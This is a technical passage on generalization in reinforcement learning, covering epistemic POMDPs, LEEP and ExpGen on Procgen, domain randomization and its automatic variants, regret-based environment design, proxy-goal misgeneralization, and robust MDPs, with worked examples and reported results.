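Suppose the agent sees a new picture that shows a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, with no discounting and no time limit. An agent that always guesses "shirt" is right on its first guess 64% of the time, but the other 36% of the time it repeats the same wrong guess forever.

A memoryless agent can do better by guessing at random. Let q be its probability of guessing "shirt" on each step. If the picture is a shirt, the agent needs 1/q guesses on average, of which 1/q − 1 are wrong. If it is a coat, the average number of wrong guesses is 1/(1 − q) − 1. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an expected cost of

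C(q) = 0.64/q + 0.36/(1 − q) − 1.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.64/q² = 0.36/(1 − q)². Taking square roots gives q/(1 − q) = 0.8/0.6, so q = 4/7, and the expected cost is 0.96.

The same steps work for any number of labels. Let p(y) be the posterior probability of label y and π(y) the probability that the agent guesses it. The agent has to minimize the sum of p(y)/π(y) over all labels, with the π(y) adding up to 1. At the minimum, p(y)/π(y)² has the same value for every label, so π(y) is proportional to √p(y).

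| Strategy | Wrong guesses if it's a shirt | Wrong guesses if it's a coat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 0 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Guess in proportion to p (0.64 and 0.36) | 0.56 | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| Guess in proportion to √p (4/7 and 3/7) | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |

Guessing each label with a probability equal to its chance of being right does no better than tossing a coin. The square-root rule does slightly better than both, but remembering the previous guess helps far more. Always guessing "shirt" would be the best strategy if the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary classification. It is the worst strategy here only because the agent has to guess again after a mistake, and it would keep giving the same wrong answer.

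### What the best policy can look like

The elimination strategy shows why a Bayes-optimal policy may need memory. A wrong guess is evidence about which environment the agent is in, and an agent that forgets the guess throws that evidence away. If the delivery robot has just found a door locked, it should try another route, even if the camera image is the same as it was a minute ago. (The section on adaptation after deployment covers policies that learn to use memory this way.)

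Randomness can partly make up for a lack of memory, which may help explain why agents in the Procgen game Miner did so much better with sampled actions than with greedy ones. Developers often add an entropy bonus to PPO to reward the policy for keeping its choices random. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can fail badly, because the bonus doesn't depend on where the agent is uncertain. Their proof uses a branching maze. Suppose the agent makes 20 left-or-right choices in a row, and the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. Any other ending sends the agent back to the start. An agent with no randomness never reaches the goal if it has settled on the wrong side. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the first junction and then keeps going in the same direction, so it succeeds on half of its attempts. If it also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each later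 junction, it succeeds on only about 7%.

The proof applies to policies that keep a minimum amount of randomness in every state, and a weak entropy bonus may leave less than that. For some tasks, the bonus also produces the best memoryless policy. In a guessing task like the one above, this happens if the posterior is proportional to the square of the policy's action probabilities, as the square-root rule requires.

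A policy that is optimal in nearly every environment can still be a bad choice. Suppose the action "switch" earns 1 point per step in environment A and loses 199 in environment B, while "stay" earns nothing in either. If A has a probability of 99%, always switching is optimal with 99% probability, but it loses 1 point per step on average (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199). Choosing at random loses only half a point, and staying loses nothing. This calculation works only if the reward reflects how bad the rare outcome is. Averaging over environments won't make a delivery robot careful on stairs if its reward penalizes a fall no more than a late parcel.

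Finally, the best policy may take an action that is optimal in no single environment. Suppose environments A and B are equally likely, and an agent can use one of two switches or stay put for 0 points. Switch 1 earns 1 point in A and loses 2 in B, and switch 2 does the opposite. Staying is never the best action for an agent that knows which environment it is in, but each switch loses half a point on average, so a memoryless agent should stay. No method that only combines the optimal policies for A and B could find this answer. An agent with memory could try one switch, see the reward and then use the better switch for the rest of the episode. This works only if the agent can recover from a wrong first try.

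### LEEP

Nobody can write down the true posterior for a video game, let alone an office building. Even with a known posterior, exact planning is usually infeasible because the agent must plan over every belief it might come to hold as well as every state (*EUBRL*, 2025). Ghosh and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP).

LEEP first approximates draws from the posterior by bootstrapping. It samples the training levels with replacement to make four overlapping sets. If each set takes 200 draws from 200 levels, it will contain about 127 different levels. LEEP then uses PPO to train one policy on each set. Together, the four policies get as much experience as a single PPO agent would.

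A link function combines the four into the policy that acts at test time. For each action, it takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π(a|s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a|s) / Σ maxᵢ πᵢ(a′|s), with the sum running over all actions a′.

Suppose three policies give "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, while the fourth gives "left" 0.1 and "right" 0.9. Averaging them would give "left" 0.7. LEEP instead takes the maximum for each action, which is 0.9 for both, and rescales these to sum to 1, so each action gets 0.5. An action can therefore remain likely even if only one policy favors it, which makes sense if any of the four might be the one that works in the new level. When all four policies give the same probabilities, the combined policy does too.

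During training, each policy also pays a penalty for differing from the combined one. Its loss is

L(πᵢ) = L_PPO(πᵢ) + α E[ KL(πᵢ ‖ π) ],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and α is 1. The penalty comes from a lower bound that Ghosh and colleagues prove. The combined policy's return in the approximate POMDP is at least the average return of the separate policies on their own sets of levels, minus a term that grows with their disagreement. They also prove that a large enough penalty would make the combined policy optimal for that approximate problem. This guarantee doesn't cover LEEP as they ran it. With four policies, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the theorem needs an α of about 3,500, and it uses the square root of the divergence. Rahme adds that the gradient step in LEEP only approximates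 the one that the theory calls for.

### What LEEP achieved

Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games. Rahme gives the scores on new levels after 25 million steps. The last row shows the scores that *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) treats as trivial performance.

| | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
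| PPO | 5.11 | 2.84 | 3.89 | 1.68 |
| PPO with a context encoder | 5.25 | 2.83 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| LEEP | 6.53 | 3.73 | 4.16 | 1.69 |
| Trivial performance | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

LEEP clearly did better than PPO in Maze. An agent earns 10 points for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise, so the scores mean that LEEP solved about 65% of new mazes and PPO 51%. In Heist, LEEP raised the score from below the trivial score to just above it, which is a real improvement over PPO, but it still played Heist poorly. The BigFish scores varied too much between runs to show which method was better. The methods tied in Dodgeball at this point in training, although Ghosh and colleagues report a clear advantage for LEEP over their full training run.

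PPO and LEEP were also trained on only 50 mazes. PPO's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP's score did not decline in this way.

Several ablations, tests that remove or change one component, help show where the gain comes from. In Maze, ensembles of one, two, four and eight policies scored 5.11, 5.85, 6.53 and 6.91, with the same number of updates per policy. Four policies without the disagreement penalty scored 5.78, so the ensemble alone accounts for just under half of the improvement over PPO. Penalties of 1 and 10 worked about equally well, while 100 removed the benefit. Taking the maximum of the policies worked better than averaging them. Distral, an earlier method that links policies for different tasks, sped up learning on the training levels but did not improve results on new ones.

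Rahme used the context encoder in the table to test whether memory alone would be enough for a policy to do well on new levels. The encoder takes the episode so far as input, predicts which training level the agent is in, and passes what it has learned to the policy. It identified the level correctly more than 99% of the time, yet the policy did no better on new levels. The theory predicts this result, because the agent could already see which level it was in.

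### Tests on more games

Zisselman and colleagues ran LEEP on all 16 Procgen games, using the original code. It beat PPO in Maze, Heist and BigFish and had a lower average score in the other 13, sometimes by a wide margin. They also tested their own method, ExpGen, and IDAAC, an earlier method that trains a policy to ignore irrelevant features of the image. These are some of the scores on new levels:

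| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |

LEEP's worst results come from failing to learn the training levels rather than failing to generalize from them. In Miner it scored only 1.9 on its training levels, compared with 11.3 for PPO, and doubling the training time didn't help. These results count against LEEP as a general-purpose algorithm more than against the theory behind it.

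ExpGen keeps the idea of acting differently under uncertainty but replaces LEEP's random actions with skilled exploration. Zisselman and colleagues train one policy with memory only to visit as many different states as possible, and ten ordinary policies to earn reward. At test time, the agent follows the ordinary policies when enough of them agree on an action. Otherwise, it explores for a random number of steps, then checks again. In Maze, the same kind of ensemble scored 6.2 with random actions in place of exploration, so the skilled exploration accounts for most of the gain.

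Exploration also transfers better than reward-seeking does. After training on 200 mazes, the exploring policy's score fell by 1.7% on new mazes, while the reward-seeking policy's fell by 38.8%. A policy that can search a maze has less to memorize about any particular one.

Other problems also matter. In BigFish, the main difficulty seems to be changes in appearance, and IDAAC's score is three times ExpGen's. ExpGen also needs tuning for each game. The number of policies that must agree ranges from eight in Heist to one in CoinRun, and a threshold of one in effect switches the exploration off.

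Another of their experiments shows that hiding information from the agent isn't enough to make its policy work in new mazes. They hid the walls and the goal, so that the agent saw only its own position, and trained a policy with memory on 128 mazes. The policy solved 85% of them, apparently by bumping into walls until it could tell which maze it was in. In new mazes it did no better than a random policy.

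Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploring at test time is dangerous where one wrong action can cause a disaster. A wrong turn in Maze wastes time, but a delivery robot that explores whenever its policies disagree may do so at the top of a staircase and fall.

### Blindfolded demonstrators

The argument also applies to robots that learn by copying people. A person who can see the whole maze walks straight to the goal, and a robot that copies those walks learns routes it can't reuse in a new maze. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from the demonstrators to make them search. The trained policies still received the full image.

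In Procgen's Maze and Heist, policies that copied blindfolded players did as well on training levels as policies that copied ordinary players, and better on new levels. The blindfolded demonstrations were longer, but doubling the number of ordinary ones didn't close the gap in Maze. The researchers then taught a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes, using demonstrations with square and star-shaped pegs. With ordinary demonstrations, the robot succeeded on 20% of attempts with a plus-shaped peg and 17% with an elliptical one, shapes it hadn't trained on. When the demonstrators couldn't see the shape of the hole, these rates rose to 100% and 96%.

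The theory bounds the shortfall on new tasks by several terms. One grows with √(I/m), where I is the amount of information the demonstrator has about the specific task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated, so halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m. Another term grows if the blindfold makes the demonstrator worse at the task. When heavy noise blurred the demonstrators' view, they succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot did poorly too.

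### When one policy can't cover every possibility

A policy without memory can compromise between possible environments only if they call for similar behaviour. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) contrasts small changes in mass or friction with an actuator that may be wired backwards. One policy can handle a range of friction levels reasonably well. But if the same command drives a robot forwards in one environment and backwards in another, no fixed response to the current state can make progress in both. The agent has to find out which environment it is in and adjust its actions to match.

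The same reasoning applies to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats offline learning as an epistemic POMDP because the agent remains uncertain about the dynamics in situations the data rarely cover.

### If the prior is wrong

The link between the epistemic POMDP and test performance depends on the prior over possible buildings. Developers can't check this prior because they don't know the true distribution, and a policy that is Bayes-optimal under an inaccurate prior may not perform well at test time.

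How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose the agent believes that the picture is a shirt with probability 0.64, but only 10% of pictures like this one are shirts. With the square-root rule, the agent then makes 1.28 wrong guesses on average, about twice the 0.60 it would make with the correct probabilities. But if the agent gives "coat" a probability of zero, it never guesses "coat", so when the picture is a coat it keeps guessing wrong forever. Elimination is less fragile here because an agent that tries every label eventually reaches the right one, whatever order it tries them in.

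LEEP is vulnerable to the more serious error because all four of its policies train on resampled versions of the same levels. Differences between the policies can reflect uncertainty about how to weigh those levels, but none of the policies trains on anything else. All four may choose the same wrong action at the automatic doors from the earlier example.

A developer who distrusts the prior can give more weight to bad possibilities. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes the epistemic POMDP as "ambiguity-neutral", meaning it weighs each environment by its probability alone, whereas an ambiguity-averse method is deliberately pessimistic about what is uncertain. In the clothing example, an agent without memory could limit its worst case by ignoring the probabilities and tossing a fair coin. It would then make 1 wrong guess on average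 whichever label was right, compared with 1.33 under the square-root rule if the picture was a coat. If the prior was correct, tossing the coin would add only 0.04 wrong guesses on average.

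## Choosing the training environments

A developer with a simulator can choose which environments a policy trains in. They decide which features to vary, how widely to vary them, and whether to fix the range in advance or adjust it as the policy improves. The standard approach, domain randomization, draws each feature's value at random from a chosen range for every episode, so the policy has to work across the whole range.

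Policies that train in a single simulated world can fail as soon as they leave it. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports a policy that trained without randomization or noise and survived 95% of runs in a noiseless simulator. In the physical test, strong vibrations made the robot fall at once. Perception can fail in the same way. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to estimate the cube's orientation from camera images. When trained without randomization, the network had an error of 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. Randomization raised the error on simulated images to 6.5° but reduced the error on real ones to 7.8°.

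### Which features to vary

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists common candidates for randomization, including mass, friction, motor strength, delays, sensor noise and outside disturbances. For tasks that need precision, it recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomizing what remains uncertain. A developer who can weigh the delivery robot doesn't need to train it at half and double its weight. Floor friction still needs randomizing because it varies between buildings, and the developer can't measure it in a building that hasn't been chosen yet. Implausible combinations of parameters can do harm by teaching the policy to ignore relationships that hold in reality.

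Developers can only randomize what the simulator exposes. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a simulator's physical parameters has the same effect as adding an extra torque at the robot's joints. The simulator's equations limit which extra torques these changes can produce. For example, a simplified motor model may leave out resistance that depends on the joint's position, and no setting of the model's parameters will produce it.

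Their alternative is to draw random weights for a small neural network at the start of each episode. At every step, the network turns the robot's current state into an extra torque. The policy is trained against a new kind of disturbance in each episode, and nobody has to specify its physical cause. On a 100 kg humanoid robot, this made walking policies more robust than standard randomization did. Akkaya and colleagues had already used random networks to stand in for physical effects missing from their simulator.

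### How widely to vary them

A range of training environments that is too narrow may exclude the real system. If the range is too wide, the policy may fail to learn the task, or it may settle for cautious behaviour that works in every environment but does not perform especially well in any. Cha and colleagues describe choosing the range as balancing generalization against performance.

Developers often set the range of training values by judgement. In *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the laser's operators estimated one uncertain parameter at about 2, so the researchers trained on values from 1.5 to 2.5. The paper calls choosing such bounds "inherently brittle". Even when the bounds are correct, sampling uniformly between them can misrepresent real conditions, because it makes extreme values as common as middle ones.

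In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is safe to make the training range wide enough to cover every condition in deployment. They trained policies with PPO and two other algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, scaling five physical properties by random factors. For mass, the narrowest training range was 0.85 to 1.15 times normal and the widest was 0.5 to 1.8. They then tested the policies on conditions outside the narrowest range, such as masses of 0.70 to 0.85 and 1.15 to 1.30 times normal.

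The two widest ranges covered all the test conditions, but training on them didn't consistently work better than training on narrower ones. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, policies from the narrowest range did well even though they had never trained under the test conditions. Results were mixed in this way for all three algorithms. Hamed and colleagues tested only the best of several training runs for each setting, so their results don't show how often wide ranges make training fail altogether.

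A wider range of training environments spreads a policy's experience more thinly. If the five properties vary independently, only about one environment in 600 from the widest range has all five values inside the narrowest range. A policy trained on the widest range therefore gets very little practice under near-normal conditions, which are the conditions the real robot is most likely to face.

A good range doesn't guarantee safety either. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, but the policy from domain randomization still breaks a safety limit on the real system. This could happen, for example, with a delivery robot that is allowed to scrape a wall at most 5 times per 100 deliveries. A shortcut saves time and causes 4.9 scrapes per 100 deliveries in every simulator, but 5.2 in reality. Training favours the shortcut because it earns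 more reward and stays within the limit in simulation. Optimization tends to push a policy close to its limits, where a small simulator error can make it unsafe. A developer can guard against this by setting a stricter limit in the simulator than in reality.

### Ranges that widen as the policy improves

Akkaya and colleagues avoided choosing the width by hand. Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single simulated environment whose parameters match measurements of the real robot. It then adjusts the range of each parameter as follows:

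1. Pick one parameter and set it to the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw the others at random from their own ranges.
2. Run the policy in that environment and record how well it does.
3. After enough runs at that end of the range, average the results. If the average is above a high threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.

For example, the range for floor friction might currently run from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal. If the policy does well at 1.2, the upper end moves to 1.25, while the lower end stays at 0.8 until the policy does well there too.

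In the test of the method, the robot hand had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. The table gives the average number of successes before the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

| Training ranges | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

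The first two policies differed only in their training environments. They did about equally well in simulation, so testing only there would not have revealed the fivefold difference on the robot. The automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide per parameter, going by the entropies Akkaya and colleagues report. The third policy trained on even wider ranges, but also for longer and on more computers, so width alone may not explain its lead. Each robot score comes from only ten trials.

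Hand-tuned ranges can also go out of date. An older policy had averaged 18.8 successes on the robot, but it averaged 4.0 when it was rerun after changes to the hardware and the simulation.

These results may seem to conflict with those of Hamed and colleagues, who found no steady benefit from wider ranges. A likely explanation is the order in which the policy meets the environments. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on fixed ranges copied from the automatic method, learning was slower than with gradual widening, and the wider the fixed range, the slower it was. Their policies also had memory, which let them adjust to each environment during an episode. (The section on adaptation returns to this.)

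With a Rubik's cube that had built-in sensors, the best policy completed half of a standard scramble in 60% of ten trials and the full scramble in 20%. (Scrambling is as hard for the hand as solving.) Those rates fell to 20% and zero when the policy relied on cameras alone.

Automatic domain randomization keeps widening the ranges as long as the policy performs well enough, even into conditions that will never occur. Self-paced methods instead move training towards a target distribution that the developer specifies. *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Sahraei Ardakani and Song, 2026) describes a version in which training can begin with easy contexts. If the policy's average return is below a minimum, the next distribution shifts towards contexts where the policy does well. Otherwise, it shifts towards the target. A cap on the size of each shift prevents abrupt changes.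 Self-paced methods suit a developer who knows roughly which buildings the robot will serve, and automatic widening is more suitable without that knowledge.

### NavRL++

Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, apply several of these ideas to a policy that steers a robot around fixed and moving obstacles. They first train it with PPO in a clean simulator, adding obstacles in stages. They then fine-tune it with five kinds of disturbance, some of them based on measurements from real robots:

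- random errors in the estimated positions and speeds of the robot and the obstacles
- a 30% chance of missing each moving obstacle that the sensors would have detected
- delays of up to 0.1 seconds in the inputs
- delays of up to 0.04 seconds in carrying out an action
- a controller that responds with 60% to 140% of its normal strength.

To find out which disturbances matter most, they took a policy trained only in the clean simulator and tested it with each disturbance in environments with moving obstacles. Missed obstacles lowered the success rate the most, by more than 5%. Each of the others lowered it by about 1% to 3%. All of them together lowered it by more than 10%, and by more than 15% in the most crowded environments.

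Their ablations compare five versions of the system. Every test includes the disturbances, and every environment accounts for 10,000 attempts.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Earlier system (NavRL) | 63.1% |
| Improved training | 92.9% |
| Improved training and disturbances | 77.3% |
| Improved training and new network | 90.5% |
| Improved training, new network and disturbances (NavRL++) | 94.1% |

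Most of the improvement came from better training in the clean simulator. One important change was to draw a random destination for every episode instead of using a fixed set, as the earlier system had. This raised success rates at every stage. Adding obstacles in stages also helped, especially during fine-tuning, where it improved success by about 10%. But the added difficulty in the last two stages of fine-tuning slightly reduced success, so Xu and colleagues left those stages out.

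Training with disturbances helped only the new network, which receives two seconds of history. It cut the success rate of the old network, which receives only a single moment, by more than 15 percentage points. Nearly all of that loss came in environments without moving obstacles. Xu and colleagues say only that the disturbances did not improve the old network, and the cause isn't clear. The result fits the previous section's argument that a policy facing hidden differences between environments may need memory. Developers who add randomization should check that the policy can observe or remember enough to respond to it.

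These tests used the same kinds of disturbance as the fine-tuning. In a harder test, Xu and colleagues moved the policy to a simulator with different physics and sensor models. NavRL++ succeeded there in at least 99 of 100 attempts among fixed obstacles. Among moving obstacles, it succeeded in 94, 85 and 81 attempts as the environment became more crowded, compared with 68, 65 and 50 for the earlier system. The same policy also steered a quadcopter and a four-legged robot around pedestrians, but the researchers report no success rates for those runs, and a separate safety filter could correct the policy's commands. Xu and colleagues consider the remaining collisions in environments with moving obstacles a serious limitation.

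### Choosing levels by regret

In all these methods, someone decides in advance which features can vary and what range or target is sensible. Unsupervised environment design instead trains the policy against an adversary that searches a large space of levels for ones that expose the policy's weaknesses.

An adversary that looked for the lowest return would be of little use, as these three imaginary buildings show:

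| Building | Best possible return | Policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient at the front desk | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Recipient on the third floor | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Entrance bricked up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The lowest return is in the bricked-up building, where no robot can deliver anything and there is nothing to learn. The highest regret is on the third floor, where the policy does badly and a better one would do well. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore looks for levels that are difficult for the current policy but possible to solve. The policy's objective is to make its regret as small as possible on the level where it is largest:

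minimize over π: max over θ of regret(π; θ).

This objective is called minimax regret. (The next section covers methods that do optimize worst-case return, over a limited set of models.)

Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, an algorithm Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates regret by training a second policy alongside the first, while a third network builds the levels. The estimate is the second policy's return minus the first's, and both the second policy and the level builder earn reward for making it large. If the second policy scores 0.9 in a building and the first scores 0.2, the estimate is 0.7. If both score zero, the estimate is zero, even if a better policy could have made the delivery.

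Prioritized level replay draws levels from a random generator, so it doesn't need a level builder. It estimates the policy's regret on each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer. In the robust version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, the policy trains only on levels from the buffer, and new levels are evaluated only to decide whether to add them. A related method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to levels from the buffer and keeps an edited level if its estimated regret is high. This can produce many variants of a rare but useful level, whereas plain replay gets another only if the generator happens to produce one.

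For both methods, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret as the highest return the policy had achieved on a level minus its current average return on that level. This estimate is too low if the policy has never found a good solution, and too high if it was once lucky. In the earlier example of a building with an unreliable lift, the robot averaged 0.45 and its true regret was only 0.05. But it will have scored 1.00 on days when the lift worked, which gives an estimate of 0.55. The adversary could then keep choosing that building even though the robot has almost nothing left to learn there.

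### Training in generated worlds

All these methods need a simulator. A developer who has only recordings can train a world model, a network that predicts the next observation and reward from recent observations and actions. They can then train the policy inside this model. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) combined this approach with prioritized replay. For each of seven Procgen games, they trained a world model on a million steps from 200 levels, recorded from a mix of skilled, mediocre and random players.

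A "level" here is a starting point from the recordings together with a number of steps to imagine from it. Instead of calculating regret, they scored each level by how often things turned out better than the policy's value function predicted. At each step k, the prediction error is

δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ),

and the score, for an episode of T steps, is

score = (1/T) Σ Σ (γλ)^(k−t) max(0, δₖ).

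The outer sum runs over every step t, the inner one over every step k from t onwards, and λ is a constant that gives later errors less weight. In a three-step episode with errors of 0, 2 and −1 and γλ = 0.9, the negative error counts as zero, so the inner sums are 1.8, 2 and 0. The score is their average, about 1.27. A high score suggests that the level offers more reward than the policy usually obtains, which is roughly what regret measures.

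The table gives average scores on new levels in four of the games. The first row shows the best of six methods that learned directly from the recordings.

| Method | CoinRun | Jumper | Maze | Heist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method without a world model | 5.31 | 3.92 | 4.32 | 2.10 |
| World model, random levels | 5.36 | 4.11 | 4.62 | 2.19 |
| World model, prioritized levels | 6.20 | 5.78 | 5.41 | 2.91 |

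A world model with randomly chosen levels did only slightly better than the best of the other methods, so most of the gain came from choosing which imagined levels to train on. As training went on, the method chose longer episodes more often, and a curriculum emerged without anyone designing it.

The policies were still weak in absolute terms. A completed Heist level is worth 10 points, so a score of 2.91 means that they finished only about 29% of new levels. The world model is also limited by its recordings. If they contain no automatic doors, it can't reliably predict how one behaves. Prioritizing good surprises may even make the model's errors more harmful, because a reward predicted by mistake also looks like an unexpectedly good outcome.

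### How a proxy goal survives training

The wrong training environments can also teach a policy the wrong goal. In experiments that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had trained on levels where it was always at the far right. The levels varied hugely, but going to the coin never earned more reward than going right. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere in 2% of training levels, the failure disappeared.

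Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically. The true goal might be to reach the recipient, while the proxy goal is to reach the front desk. In most training levels, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly also does as well as possible at the true goal. In a separating level, such as a building where the recipient is on the third floor, a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly at the true goal.

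Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that one training level in 1,000 is a separating level. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other 999 levels and at most 1 in the separating level, so its average loss in training is at most 0.001. If it loses 0.8 in each separating level, its average loss is 0.0008 in training, but 0.4 in deployment if half of the levels there are separating levels, and 0.8 if all of them are.

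Their first theorem generalizes this calculation. Let α be the share of separating levels in training, β their share in deployment, and C a lower bound on the return that can be lost by pursuing the proxy in each of them. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no greater than ε, one of the policies that training might find pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC there. Domain randomization maximizes average return over a fixed distribution, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible. Which nearly optimal policy training finds depends on the network and the algorithm, and the theorem doesn't model either.

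The second theorem concerns minimax regret, the lowest achievable worst-case regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum, its average regret is at most ε under any distribution of levels in the space that the adversary can search. Because a policy can observe which level it is in, one policy can be optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so also on average. With ε = 0.001, a policy that loses 0.8 in separating levels doesn't meet the theorem's condition, however rare those levels are.

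The guarantee is so strong because it requires the policy to do nearly as well as possible in every level. A policy within 0.001 of the best average return could still fail completely in one level per 1,000, which a limit of 0.001 on the worst case prevents. The theorem would rule out falls down the stairs as firmly as wrong goals, provided that a better policy could avoid them. The theorem doesn't establish whether an algorithm can find such a policy. If the policy can't observe everything about the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound grows accordingly.

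Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that maximizing worst-case return doesn't give the same protection. If the space includes a maze with no way to the goal, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so a proxy-seeking policy is as good as any other by that standard.

### Testing regret-based training in mazes

The experiments tested these ideas on a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In the first, the mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and is rewarded only for opening chests. Most training levels in the third maze have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. The separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time.

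The share of separating levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the policies were then tested only on separating levels. Policies trained with domain randomization needed about 10% separating levels to learn the right goal in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. With fewer, they still moved competently but pursued the proxy.

Regret-based methods usually needed fewer separating levels. In the corner task, all of them learned the right goal when 1% of levels were separating, and some did with a smaller share. As the theory predicts, they succeeded by finding the rare separating levels and training on them more often. The strongest combination was ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return, which remained robust at every nonzero share tested, even 1 in 100,000. That calculation is possible in a small maze, where an ordinary search algorithm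 can find the best route, but not in most real tasks.

With estimated regret, every method failed once separating levels became rare enough. In the key task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain domain randomization. In levels with only three chests, the mouse rarely opened many by chance, so the highest return on record was too low. If the mouse could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and opens one on average, its estimated regret is zero. The adversary therefore didn't choose the levels that would have corrected the policy. ACCEL seems to have made this worse because it could search more freely than simple replay, and so followed the misleading estimates further.

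The method also assumes that the developer can generate separating levels and that the reward in them is correct. If the simulator can only place the recipient at the front desk, no adversary can show the robot that the desk isn't the goal. When the generator produced no separating levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. If the developer wrote the reward as "reach the desk", regret-based training would produce a robot that reliably goes to the desk, even when the recipient is elsewhere.

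A developer who already suspects a particular proxy may not need an adversary. They can list what always accompanies the reward in training, such as the front desk, and break that link in some of the levels. In the three mazes and CoinRun, policies learned the right goal with ordinary training once such levels made up between 1% and 10% of the total. Regret-based training is most useful for proxies that nobody has thought of, as long as the level generator can produce levels that separate them from the true goal.

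## Training against the worst plausible environment

Domain randomization maximizes a policy's average return, so a policy can fail badly in a few environments if it does well in the rest. Robust reinforcement learning instead maximizes return in the worst environment of a chosen collection, called the uncertainty set. (Minimax regret, from the previous section, is also a worst-case objective, but for regret rather than return.) Robust reinforcement learning suits a developer who has a simulator and believes the real building differs from it by a limited amount.

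### The robust MDP

A robust MDP has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary MDP, but it has a set U of possible transition functions in place of a single one. In the standard version, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, U contains every transition function within a distance σ of a nominal model, such as the developer's simulator. The distance σ is the set's radius. The objective is

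maximize over π: min over P in U of V(π; P),

where V(π; P) is the expected return of policy π under transition function P. One can picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the worst P. The Bellman equation changes in one place:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min Σ P(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

The minimum runs over the transition probabilities that the set allows for s and a, the sum over next states s′, and the maximum over next actions a′. Repeatedly applying the equation to any starting estimate leads to its unique solution, as in an ordinary MDP.

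This works only if the set is rectangular, which means that the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. Without this separation, the adversary's choice in one corridor would limit its choices in the next, and the problem could not be split into single steps. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) cites two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, that proved the separation keeps the calculation tractable. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) describes a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, which lets the adversary coordinate its choices across the actions in one state.

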